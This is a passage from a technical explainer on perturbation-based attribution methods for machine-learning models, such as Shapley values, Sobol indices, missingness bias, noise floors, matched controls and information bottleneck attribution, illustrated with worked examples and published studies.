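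The fit uses a method called LASSO, which penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the data because, even in long texts, only a few sentences changed the response's probability by a factor of two or more when deleted. The penalty also reduces the number of runs needed. For a response about the weather in Antarctica, based on a text of 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed only 32 random subsets, compared with 99 runs for leave-one-out. The linear function fitted well because two sentences had most of the influence, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects.

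Random subsets help with the passage about the bridge because some of them omit sentence B, and in those subsets removing A changes the output. Both sentences then get positive scores instead of the zeros they get from leave-one-out, although the scores shrink as more sentences repeat the fact.

Random subsets are less suited to a response that needs many sentences together. If it requires ten particular sentences, a random subset contains all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average, so a sample of 32 subsets has a 97% chance of including none that would let the model produce the response. Leave-one-out would give each of the ten sentences a high score after 99 runs. ContextCite's small sample therefore works only if the response has few important sources.

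### Shapley values

To calculate a Shapley value, one starts with every feature removed and restores them one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output at the moment it returns, over all possible orders:

φi = Σ [ |K|! (d − |K| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(K with i) − v(K) ]

The sum covers every set K that does not contain i, and |K| is the number of features in K. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in K return before i.

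Two features can return in only two orders. For OR, x1 adds 1 if it returns first and 0 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is ½. For AND, x1 adds 0 if it returns first and 1 if second, which also gives ½. For XOR, it adds 1 if first and −1 if second, which gives 0. The values for x2 are the same.

Unlike leave-one-out scores, Shapley values always add up to the difference between the output with all features and the output with none. This is 1 for OR and AND and 0 for XOR. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, call this property completeness. They show that Shapley values are the only scores that combine it with four others:

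- a feature on which the function does not depend gets zero;
- interchangeable features with the same values get equal scores;
- if a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its scores;
- nearly identical inputs get nearly identical scores.

Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete of these summaries for similar reasons. The case is strong for dividing a prediction among its features, but weaker for finding out what a particular removal would do. No removal in the OR example changes the output by ½. An applicant who asks whether the bank would have decided differently without one field needs the leave-one-out score.

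The averaging also gives features the same scores in OR and AND, even though either feature is enough for OR and both are necessary for AND. With two features, the Shapley value is the mean of the leave-one-out score and the change from adding the feature to an empty input. These are 0 and 1 for OR, and 1 and 0 for AND, so the mean is 1/2 in both cases. Reporting the two numbers separately would preserve the distinction and, with many features, take fewer model runs than computing Shapley values.

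Shapley and Banzhaf values are equal in the examples so far, but they can differ when there are more features. If a model computes the AND of ten features, each feature makes a difference only when the other nine are present. A random mask keeps all nine with probability 1/512, so the Banzhaf value is about 0.002. The Shapley value is 0.1, because each feature is restored last in a tenth of all orderings. The OR of ten features gives the same two values, while leave-one-out gives each feature 1 for AND and 0 for OR.

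An exact calculation needs the model's output for all 2^d subsets of the d features. Twenty features take about a million runs, and 25 take about 34 million. Ancona and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. A photograph divided into 196 patches has about 10^59 subsets.

The usual solution is to sample random orders and average the changes along each one. For 196 patches, a hundred orders take about 19,500 runs. The estimates are right on average but vary from one sample to the next. Another approach fits a linear function to the model's outputs on random masks, as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. These weights are highest for masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing. Ancona and colleagues avoid sampling by passing the average effect of random subsets through the network layer by layer, which is much faster but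 requires access to the network's internals.

### Sobol indices

Sobol indices come from sensitivity analysis, in which engineers and scientists vary the inputs of a simulation at random and work out how much of the variation in its output each input accounts for. Let Y be the output, Xi the randomly varied feature i, and X−i all the other features. The first-order index is:

Si = Var( E[Y | Xi] ) / Var(Y)

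To calculate the numerator, one fixes Xi at each of its values, averages the output over everything else and measures how much this average varies. The total index instead fixes all the other features, measures how much the output still varies with Xi, and averages the result:

Ti = E[ Var(Y | X−i) ] / Var(Y)

When the inputs to OR are independent and each equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is 1 in three cases out of four, so its variance is ¾ × ¼ = 3/16. The average output is 1 when x1 is 1 and ½ when x1 is 0. The variance of these two averages is 1/16, and dividing it by 3/16 gives x1 a first-order index of ⅓. The total index uses the variance that remains when x2 is fixed. This is 0 when x2 is 1, because x1 then has no effect, and ¼ when x2 is 0, because the output then equals x1. The average is ⅛, and dividing it by 3/16 gives a total index of ⅔. AND has the same indices.

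For XOR, the output has a variance of ¼. Its average is ½ whether x1 is 0 or 1, so the first-order index of x1 is 0. But once x2 is fixed, x1 determines the output. The remaining variance is ¼ whether x2 is 0 or 1, so the total index of x1 is 1.

Opposing effects can cancel in the first-order index but not in the total index. For random bits like these, the numerator of the first-order index is a quarter of the square of the feature's average effect, while the numerator of the total index is a quarter of the average squared effect. In XOR, the effects of x1 are +1 and −1, which average to 0, but their squares average to 1. Because both indices use squares, neither shows whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

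Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) apply the indices to photographs in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They fade each region by a random amount towards a fixed value, such as black, and estimate both indices from the classifier's outputs. A large gap between the two shows that a region acts mainly in combination with others. In one picture of a cat, the ear tufts mattered only when an eye was visible. The standard estimation method takes n × (d + 2) runs for n random samples and d regions, so 1,000 samples and 49 regions would take 51,000 runs. Fel and colleagues need fewer runs because they choose masks that cover the possible combinations more evenly than random ones.

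A total index of zero supports a stronger conclusion than the other zeros do. If the features vary independently, it means that the function does not vary with the feature anywhere in the tested distribution, apart from combinations with zero probability. The proof takes two lines:

1. If Ti = 0, then Var(Y | X−i = z) = 0 for every setting z of the other features, because variances are never negative and their average can be zero only if they all are.
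2. If Xi is independent of X−i, it still takes all its tested values at each z, so the output must be the same for all of them.

The second line fails when the features are not independent. Consider again the function f(x1, x2) = x1, with x2 a near-copy that agrees with x1 in 90% of cases. Once x2 is known, x1 has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The output's variance is 0.25, so the total index of x1 is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, although x1 is the only feature the function uses. If x2 is an exact copy, the index falls to 0 because knowing x2 determines x1.

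Huang and Joseph (2024), in *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices*, write that the total index is zero if and only if the model does not include the feature. This requires independent inputs, because a feature with an exact copy among the other inputs has a total index of zero even if the model uses it. They also prove that the total index equals the drop in R² (the share of the output's variance that a model predicts) when the best possible model can't use the feature. With dependent inputs, the total index should therefore be grouped with retraining and conditional sampling.

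*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) examines a way of dividing the output's variance among correlated inputs. A Shapley effect is a Shapley value in which v(K) is the share of the output's variance that the features in K explain, instead of the output itself. The effects are never negative and add up to 1. In XOR, neither bit explains any variance alone but together they explain all of it, so each gets ½, whereas the ordinary Shapley values are 0. When x2 is an exact copy of x1, each also gets ½. x2 gets credit even though the function doesn't use it, but x1 no longer drops to zero.

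In their experiments, Fel and colleagues draw the fading of each region separately, so the draws are independent by design. A zero total index would then mean that fading the region made no difference, however much the others were faded. That finding would still apply only to one photograph and one replacement value.

### What a zero means under each rule

| Rule | OR | AND | XOR | What a score of zero means |
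|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | −1 | Removing this feature alone from the full input leaves the output the same |
| RISE | 1 | ½ | ½ | The output is zero whenever the feature is present, if outputs cannot be negative |
| Linear fit, equal weights | ½ | ½ | 0 | The average effect is zero, or the fit has dropped the feature to keep the list short |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 | The feature has no effect in any combination, or its effects cancel over the orders |
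| First-order Sobol index | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | The average output is the same at every value of the feature |
| Total Sobol index | ⅔ | ⅔ | 1 | With independent inputs, the output does not vary with the feature in the tested distribution |

A feature can score zero and still be able to change the output. Each feature in OR has a leave-one-out score of zero because the other is sufficient by itself, and each feature in XOR has a Shapley value of zero because its opposite effects cancel. An investigator who finds a zero can check for the first cause by removing features together, and for the second by looking at the separate changes before averaging them.

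Even a total index of zero shows that a feature has no effect only if the index is computed exactly rather than estimated from a sample. For the AND of ten features, each feature has a total index of about 0.5. But a random mask keeps all ten features only once in 1,024 draws on average, so a sample of 300 masks would show no variation in the output about three times out of four. An investigator would then have no variance to attribute to the features and might wrongly conclude that none of them matters.

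Different rules often give different scores in practice too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no method can meet every reasonable requirement.

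## What a changed output shows

If covering a dog's face with a grey square changes a classifier's answer, the classifier's output responds to a grey square in that position. People usually want to conclude that the original answer relied on the face. To support that conclusion, the change must result from hiding the face rather than from adding the square, and it must exceed the output's ordinary variation. An equally reasonable test with a different square should also give a similar result.

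### The replacement as evidence

Replacing part of an input can add evidence as well as remove it. In radar images of floods, water usually looks dark because it returns little of the signal. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, point out that the lowest pixel value, a common choice for blanking out a patch, therefore resembles water. Filling a patch of dry land with this value removes the land and adds what looks like water. If the model's flood map then changes, either the removal or the addition could be the cause.

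A replacement can also disturb a model because the altered picture is off-distribution, meaning unlike those the model was trained on. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, called the resulting distortion missingness bias. They took 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a few at a time. They painted the patches black for a ResNet-50 and left them out of the input for a small vision transformer.

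When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It was apparently classifying the pattern of black squares. For a partly blacked-out flatworm, it predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

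Lost information alone would not explain these errors. ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. A classifier that merely lacks information should also confuse a flatworm with something similar, such as a sea slug, rather than with a puzzle. The researchers measured how close each new answer was in meaning to the original. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new answers had little connection to its content, while the transformer's stayed related to it.

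The bias also affected importance scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours and compared the lists of highest-scoring patches for each pair of colours. The lists agreed little more than random lists would, so the fill colour largely determined which patches LIME ranked highest.

These results date from 2022 and do not hold for every network, as Blücher and colleagues showed by comparing two ResNet-50s. Jain and colleagues greatly reduced the bias by retraining their own ResNet-50 with half the patches blacked out, but the retrained network is a different model.

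Leaving patches out of a transformer's input avoids the need for a fill colour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) uses this to calculate a leave-one-out score for each of a photograph's 196 patches. In some photographs, the most influential patches covered a watermark instead of the object. No black square can have caused that result, but Kang and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that the score therefore isolates the effect of the missing information. The remaining patches keep their position labels, so the network still receives the outline of the gap, and a network trained only on complete pictures may respond to an incomplete one in unexpected ways. The method also requires a transformer and access to its input stage.

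Realistic infill addresses the same problem for any image model, but the new content can itself influence the output. Blücher and colleagues note that a patch from another photograph, or one generated by a diffusion model, inevitably resembles some class. The answer may change from "dog" to "duck" because the infill looks like a duck. Averaging over several infills weakens the influence of each but requires more runs.

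### Masks that make patients look healthy

Missingness bias can also push a model towards a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, covered parts of brain scans with black patches and ran the scans through a vision transformer that detects tumours. The predictions moved towards "healthy", even when the tumour was still visible. In one case the model correctly classified the full scan as "tumour" but switched to "healthy" once black patches covered irrelevant regions. A perturbation test would count those regions as evidence for the tumour.

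To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class with and without masking:

bias = Σ q(c) × log( q(c) / p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, q(c) is the same share for masked inputs, and the sum covers all classes. If the model labels half of the complete scans "tumour" but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19. It is zero if the shares stay the same. Some of this shift can be legitimate, since a scan with its tumour hidden should look healthier. But the shift persisted when Sridhar and colleagues did not mask the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be.

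Their correction, MCal, leaves the model itself alone and adjusts only its outputs. If z is the list of raw scores that the model gives to the classes, MCal replaces it with:

corrected scores = Wz + b

Fitting sets W and b so that the corrected answer on a masked input matches the model's answer on the complete input. For two classes, W and b contain six numbers in total. Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each masked share, because the bias grows with the share of the input that is masked.

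On one of three image datasets, the correction reduced the bias from 0.170 to 0.009. Filling the patches with average pixel values reduced it only to 0.097, and making the transformer ignore the masked patches reduced it to 0.150. On one of three tabular datasets, a decision-tree program's built-in handling of missing values roughly doubled the bias, from 0.102 to 0.213. A model's own way of leaving features out is therefore not always neutral. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP were also better at finding features sufficient to preserve the model's confidence with the correction than without it.

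One weakness of the correction is that it always targets the original answer, regardless of what the mask hides. When a mask covers the entire tumour, the fit still pushes the output towards "tumour". The correction uses only the class scores, so it cannot distinguish a distortion from a real loss of evidence if both produce the same scores. The resulting explanation also describes the model combined with its correction, but an auditor may want to know about the model alone. The method also needs the raw class scores, which some commercial services withhold.

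### Pregnant men

In tabular data, shuffling one of several correlated columns creates off-distribution inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The model has no training data on pregnant men, so its predictions for them depend on how the learning method extrapolates.

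Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data, where the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1. The first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and the rest were independent. With 2,000 rows of data, shuffling made the two correlated features look more important than the other three with the same weight, both in random forests (averages of many decision trees) and in neural networks. It frequently ranked them above a feature with a weight of 1.2. For a linear model, shuffling gave the correct order.

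A smaller simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depends only on x1, but x2 is correlated with x1. In the training data, x1 and x2 are usually both high or both low, and the forest learns the right pattern for those cases. Almost no rows have a high x1 and a low x2, so each tree bases its prediction for that combination on rows where both are high or rows where both are low. The forest's output there therefore depends on x2. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into this sparse region, which makes x2 appear important. Neural networks err differently there, with predictions that vary widely from one training run to the next.

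The score describes the forest's function correctly but is misleading about the kind of data the model will receive. The dispute over marginal and conditional sampling is about this same distinction. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional sampling or retraining without the feature, both of which require fitting at least one more model.

These alternatives have the opposite tendency. For a linear model with weight β on feature j, the average increase in squared error is:

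shuffling: 2β² × Var(xj)

conditional sampling: 2β² × Var(xj | the other features)

If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.9, knowing one leaves the other with 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its variance. Conditional sampling therefore cuts the importance of each by 81%, even though the model's weights on them haven't changed. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing both correlated features and retraining the model to see what they contribute together.

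### The noise floor

An output can also change for reasons unrelated to the removal. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Setting the temperature to zero is meant to prevent this by making the model always choose the most probable word, but outputs can still differ. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at temperature zero, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in about 9%.

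The noise floor is how often, or by how much, the output differs between runs on the identical input. To measure it, an investigator runs the original input twice and compares the results in the same way as for the perturbation test. The simplest adjustment is a subtraction:

excess change = D − s

D is the share of answers that change after the removal, and s is the share that change between identical runs. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) uses this adjustment to test whether driving models depend on the camera image. The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. For example, one model changed its action in 77% of cases when a grey image replaced the real one, but in 79% when it received the same image twice.

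Suppose an investigator deletes a sentence from each of 200 passages, and the model's answer changes for 46 of them, or 23%. Rerunning the unaltered passages changes 30 answers, or 15%. If the two percentages are treated as independent samples, the difference is 8 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 16, which is weak evidence that the deletions had any effect. With 2,000 passages and the same percentages, the interval would run from about 6 to 10 points.

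The excess is not quite the share of answers that the deletion changed. With yes-or-no questions, random variation can reverse an answer that the deletion had already reversed, which hides the effect. If the deletion reverses a share r of the answers, and random variation independently reverses the outcome of any comparison with probability s, then:

D = r(1 − s) + (1 − r)s, so r = (D − s) / (1 − 2s)

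In the example, r is 0.08 / 0.70, or about 11%. The formula assumes that every question is equally unstable, which is unlikely, since answers tend to vary most when the model's margin between two options is small. At s = 0.5, the comparison gives no information. Repeating each question several times and comparing average probabilities would make better use of the data than counting changed answers.

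Subtraction also can't correct a poor definition of change. de Curtò and colleagues found a model that responded differently to blank images only because it failed to give a readable answer more often. When its answer was readable, its choice of action did not depend on whether the image was blank.

### Comparing with a harmless edit

The variation between repeated runs is too low a baseline when the test also alters the wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares variation between runs with variation between wordings for three hosted models on tasks that require calling software tools. At temperature zero, the models' results hardly changed between runs, but they changed much more when the same request was worded differently. For one Llama model, the typical spread between wordings was about 58 times the spread between runs.

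*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows how a changed output can mislead an audit. Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers, but paraphrasing one sentence without touching the gender changed 14.1%. The difference is well within sampling error, so the 14.9% figure is not good evidence of gender bias.

One method pairs each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text, and tests whether the targeted edit has the larger effect. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of medical models, only 5 of 120 tests for the influence of gender and writing style reached significance. But the method did detect a clear gender bias on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

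Gender can matter even if changing it alters answers as often as paraphrasing does. Suppose that among 100 patients, paraphrasing moves seven answers from "treat" to "do not treat" and seven the other way, while changing men to women moves 14 from "treat" to "do not treat" and none back. Both edits change 14% of the answers, but only the gender edit puts women at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate regression test for the direction of the effect. They also compare probabilities, because a probability can fall from 0.95 to 0.85 without changing the answer.

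For images, the counterpart of a paraphrase is removing the same number of random patches of the same size. Jain and colleagues did this to check LIME's explanations. With ResNet-50, removing the patches that LIME ranked highest changed the answers about as fast as removing random ones, so the changes were not evidence that LIME had found the important patches. With the transformer, removing LIME's patches had a clearly larger effect than removing random ones.

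Researchers use the same control for ablation, the removal of components inside a network. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports that removing 18 layers of one type from a small Qwen model raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to a catastrophic 268,000 or so. Removing 18 random layers raised it to about 1.7 million, so the first result doesn't show that layers of that type were especially important.

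The control has to match the amount removed as well as the number of parts. For patterns of activity inside a language model, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes adding random patterns to the control set until it removes about as much activity as the set under test. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests patterns that are each tied to a single word, and compares each one with five random controls of similar strength at the same positions in the text. At least 99.96% of the control removals kept the word's rank among the model's predictions within a factor of two of the original. Removing the patterns under test did more damage, which the strength of the activity alone can't explain.

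A random control may still be too weak a comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares removing a few directions in a network's activity with removing the same number of random ones. The network has 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction captures on average only about 0.02% of the activity, far less than a direction the network uses heavily. The paper acknowledges that its control cannot separate the effect of removing these particular directions from the effect of removing any heavily used ones. The control also used a single random draw, so it doesn't show how much results vary between draws.

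Matched controls account for the general damage that a removal does, but not for how the replacement's meaning depends on its location. In a radar image, a dark patch looks like water, so it adds false water to dry land but changes little on a lake. Random patches on land are therefore a poor control for patches on water.

### Five replacements and their maps

A change in output can be well above the noise floor and larger than in the controls, and still reflect how the investigator set up the test. Schlegel and Hänsch examined this with a network that labels each pixel of a satellite radar image as water or background. They altered one patch at a time and scored each patch by the average fall in the predicted probability of water across the area the network had labelled as water, excluding the patch itself.

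The first experiments used square patches with sides of 8, 32 and 128 pixels, as well as irregular patches that followed outlines in the image. Larger patches received larger scores because they replaced more of the image, so scores from different patch sizes are not comparable. A large square over a narrow river also covered the banks, so the river and its banks received a single score.

Next, they kept the patches at 32 by 32 pixels and compared five replacements:

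| Replacement | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Lowest pixel value | Mostly positive scores, generally higher on background than on water |
| Average background value | Water supports the prediction in some scenes and counts against it in others |
| One value sampled from the surroundings | Similar to the average background, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | Similar to the average background, with a sharper contrast between water and background |
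| The patch's own pixels in random order | High scores along the water's edge |

Some of the maps contradict each other. In scenes with wide rivers, replacing patches with the average background value gave water positive scores and background negative ones, while shuffling the pixels reversed both signs.

Both results can be correct, because the two replacements remove different things. Replacing the water with the average background value removes its darkness. Shuffling the pixels changes only their arrangement, so a dark patch stays dark. The network could rely on the darkness while small irregularities in the water's texture lower the prediction's score. The maps conflict only if one reads both as general measures of the water's importance.

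Schlegel and Hänsch also removed patches in order of their scores and tracked how well the predicted water overlapped with the real water, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the wide-river scenes, the ranking based on the lowest pixel value did poorly because the overlap declined only slowly from about 0.8 until roughly 70% of the patches were gone. With the ranking based on the average background value, the overlap fell to about 0.3 within the first 30%. This favours the second ranking, but the comparison is hardly neutral, since the check also replaced water with average background. When they used random noise in the check instead, the network labelled the altered regions as water whatever had been there before.

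Trusting only results that hold for several replacements guards against effects peculiar to one of them, such as the false lakes created by the lowest pixel value. Agreement is better evidence when the replacements are unlikely to share a fault, as with a solid colour, realistic infill and leaving the patch out. In the flood study, three of the five replacements gave similar maps because most of the data was background, so a value sampled from the surroundings or a patch from another image was usually background too. Jain and colleagues likewise found much the same bias in ResNet-50 whether they filled patches with black, the average colour, a random colour or random pixels.

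## Using noise to find what the model can do without

The tests described so far remove a chosen feature and measure the effect. Some methods instead replace as much of the input, or of the network's internal activity, with noise as they can without changing the model's answer. The replaced parts are then considered irrelevant. The main evidence for this is the unchanged output, so the value of these methods depends on what an unchanged output can prove.

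### Information bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add the noise inside an image classifier. By a middle layer, the network has turned the photograph into a coarse grid of locations, each with many numbers that record which patterns are present there. The method takes these numbers, R, and replaces them with a mixture:

Z = λ × R + (1 − λ) × noise

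The rest of the network then runs on Z, with its weights unchanged. Every number has its own λ. At λ = 1 the number passes through intact, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. The noise has the mean and variance that the number usually has, so later layers receive values of a typical size.

An optimiser then adjusts the λs to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = classification error + β × information passed

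The classification error is −log p, where p is the probability of the target class. The setting β is the price of information: a higher β makes the optimiser add more noise. For a number that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the information passed, in bits, is:

[ −ln(1 − λ) + ((1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1) / 2 ] / ln 2

This is 0 at λ = 0. For r = 1, it is about 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and 3.2 bits at λ = 0.9. To make the heat map, the method adds up the bits at each location and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. The optimiser starts with every λ at about 0.993, so the network is almost undisturbed, and makes ten adjustments using ten noisy copies each. One heat map therefore takes 100 runs. In one photograph, the faces of some monkeys scored up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree scored close to zero.

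The score is an upper bound because of a shortcut. Calculating the true information requires the distribution of Z over all possible photographs, which nobody can compute. Schulz and colleagues use a simpler distribution Q instead, in which every number follows its own bell curve independently of the rest. The exact relation is:

true information = average divergence of Z from Q, given R − divergence of Z from Q overall

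Divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is never negative. The method reports only the first term, so it can overestimate the information but not underestimate it. For example, if two neighbouring numbers always rise and fall together, the score counts their shared information twice. When the score is zero, the true amount of information must be zero too.

### Results and later versions

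Schulz and colleagues compared the method with ten baselines on the image classifiers ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In one test, they blanked out tiles of each photograph, once from the highest score to the lowest and once in reverse, and measured the gap between the two curves of the class probability. On ResNet-50 with tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, the gap was 0.573 for the best version of the method, 0.577 for the best baseline and 0.231 for ordinary occlusion. In another test, they measured the share of the highest-scoring pixels that lay inside a box people had drawn around the object. On ResNet-50, this was 62% for the method and 47% for the best baseline. The second result is less informative about the network, because the network may rely on something outside the box.

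The advantage did not hold for every task. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied the method to the language model BERT and removed the highest-scoring 11% of each text. On film reviews, this lowered the probability of the target class by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for Integrated Gradients. On news articles, it lowered the probability by 0.029, compared with 0.036 for Integrated Gradients. The results also depended on β and on the layer that received the noise.

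The choice of layer matters for images too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that the bell-curve shortcut overestimates information more in early layers, so the optimiser removes too much. In one photograph, a broom gradually disappeared from the heat map as they moved the noise towards the input. Late layers have a coarser grid, so their maps are blurrier. Zhang and colleagues instead use a late layer to guide a second search for noise on the pixels themselves. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* that any single layer misses evidence found in others, so they restrict several layers together.

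### What zero bits guarantees

According to Schulz and colleagues, a score of zero guarantees that the network does not need information from that region for its prediction. They add that this information "might still be used when no noise is added". So the guarantee is only that everything else was sufficient for the prediction when this noise was in the region.

Even this limited guarantee requires checking the network's output. If β is too high, the optimal solution is to block everything. Every region of the heat map then scores zero, and the probability of the correct class also falls to zero. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the network needs nothing in the photograph.

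The guarantee also holds strictly only for a score of zero. Schulz and colleagues extend it to scores "close to zero", but small amounts can add up. In ResNet-50, the layer they used has 28 by 28 locations for a standard photograph. If each location passed only 0.013 bits, the total would be about 10 bits, which could in principle identify one class out of 1,000. A tree that covers hundreds of locations with tiny scores might therefore still contribute something. Each location in a middle layer also draws on a wide area of pixels, so noise at the tree's locations may leave traces of the tree at neighbouring ones.

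The loss also rewards a high probability for the target class, not an unchanged one. On ResNet-50, adding the optimised noise raised the share of correct answers from 76.0% to 98.4% at the recommended β. Schulz and colleagues explain that the method learns to suppress evidence against the correct class. Suppose a photograph shows a dog beside a cat, and the cat lowers the probability of "dog". Covering the cat with noise can lower the loss in two ways, by passing less information and by raising that probability. The cat then scores zero even though removing it changes the output. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) likewise object in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* that the scores cannot be negative and so cannot show evidence against an answer.

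### Two regions that are each enough

The guarantee is easiest to misread when the input is redundant. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, A and B, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 if it receives information about either dog, but 0.01 if it receives information about neither. Passing the information about one dog takes 3 bits, and β is 0.1.

| Information passed | Classification error | Bits | Loss |
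|---|---|---|---|
| Both dogs | 0.01 | 6 | 0.61 |
| A only | 0.01 | 3 | 0.31 |
| B only | 0.01 | 3 | 0.31 |
| Neither | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

The two best solutions are equally good. One scores A zero and B 3 bits, and the other does the reverse. Both zeros are correct, because the network can do without either dog as long as it has the other. It would therefore be wrong to combine the zeros from two runs and conclude that neither dog matters.

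Leave-one-out gives both dogs a score of zero. The bottleneck leaves one with a positive score, so the heat map isn't blank, but the map can't show that the other dog would have served equally well. Random noise or a small difference in size may decide which dog scores zero. If the network combines signals from both dogs, the optimiser might instead let a weak signal through from each, giving both moderate scores.

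Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard some evidence when a photograph contains several objects of the same class. They also report slight variation between runs, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the random noise and to the many solutions where the optimiser can get stuck. Repeating the search may therefore reveal the evidence that the first run discarded. A more direct check is to replace the high-scoring object entirely with noise and run the search again. If the classifier can still give the class a high probability, the first heat map left out a second region that is sufficient on its own.

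The problem matters in medicine, where a doctor may need to see all of the diseased tissue. Demir, Irmakci and colleagues (2021), in *Information Bottleneck Attribution for Visual Explanations of Diagnosis and Prognosis*, used the method to locate COVID-19 damage in lung scans. Four physicians generally preferred its maps to those of Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based method. But the maps tended to understate the area that contributed to the diagnosis, which Demir and colleagues attribute to minimising information. If a few damaged spots are enough for the model to predict "COVID-19", keeping the rest doesn't lower the loss.

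The bridge passage shows how poorly the scores can reflect what a network uses. Suppose a network behaves like the program that reads from the top, which uses only sentence A on the intact passage. If the optimiser happens to cover A with noise, the network moves on to B and still answers 1932. A then scores zero and B gets a positive score, even though the network uses A and ignores B when the passage is intact.

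Building the bottleneck into a network during training can avoid this mismatch. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) does this for the attention pathways of a vision transformer. If the noise is also present in normal operation, the network cannot use the information that the noise blocks. But this approach can't explain an existing network that was trained without the bottleneck.

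A positive score can also appear where there is little to explain. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapts the method to models that match pictures with captions. It keeps the information in a picture that helps predict its caption, and the information in the caption that helps predict the picture. Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, show that this produces "forced explanations" when the caption doesn't belong to the picture, because the loss still rewards keeping any chance connection between them. Their version reduces the pressure to find a match when it estimates that a pair is unreliable.

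### The smallest set that fixes the output

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, ask for the smallest set of features that nearly determines the output when everything else is random. They borrow the name from data compression, where the rate is the size of the compressed file and the distortion is the error after unpacking it. In their framework, the rate is the number of features kept. For a set S, the distortion is:

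D(S) = E[ ½ (f(x) − f(y))² ]

Here y has the same values as x for the features in S and random values for the rest. A set with D(S) = 0 completely determines the output. Unlike the bottleneck's loss, distortion penalizes a rise in the output as much as a fall, so covering the cat in the earlier example would count against the explanation.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, use a small function that shows how the method works:

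f(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3)

The model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1, or if x3 is 0. The inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) both give 1. The table shows the probability that the output stays at 1 when the remaining features are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| Features kept | Input (1, 1, 1) | Input (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| x1 only, or x2 only | 3/4 | 3/4 |
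| x3 only | 1/4 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| x3 and one of the others | 1/2 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

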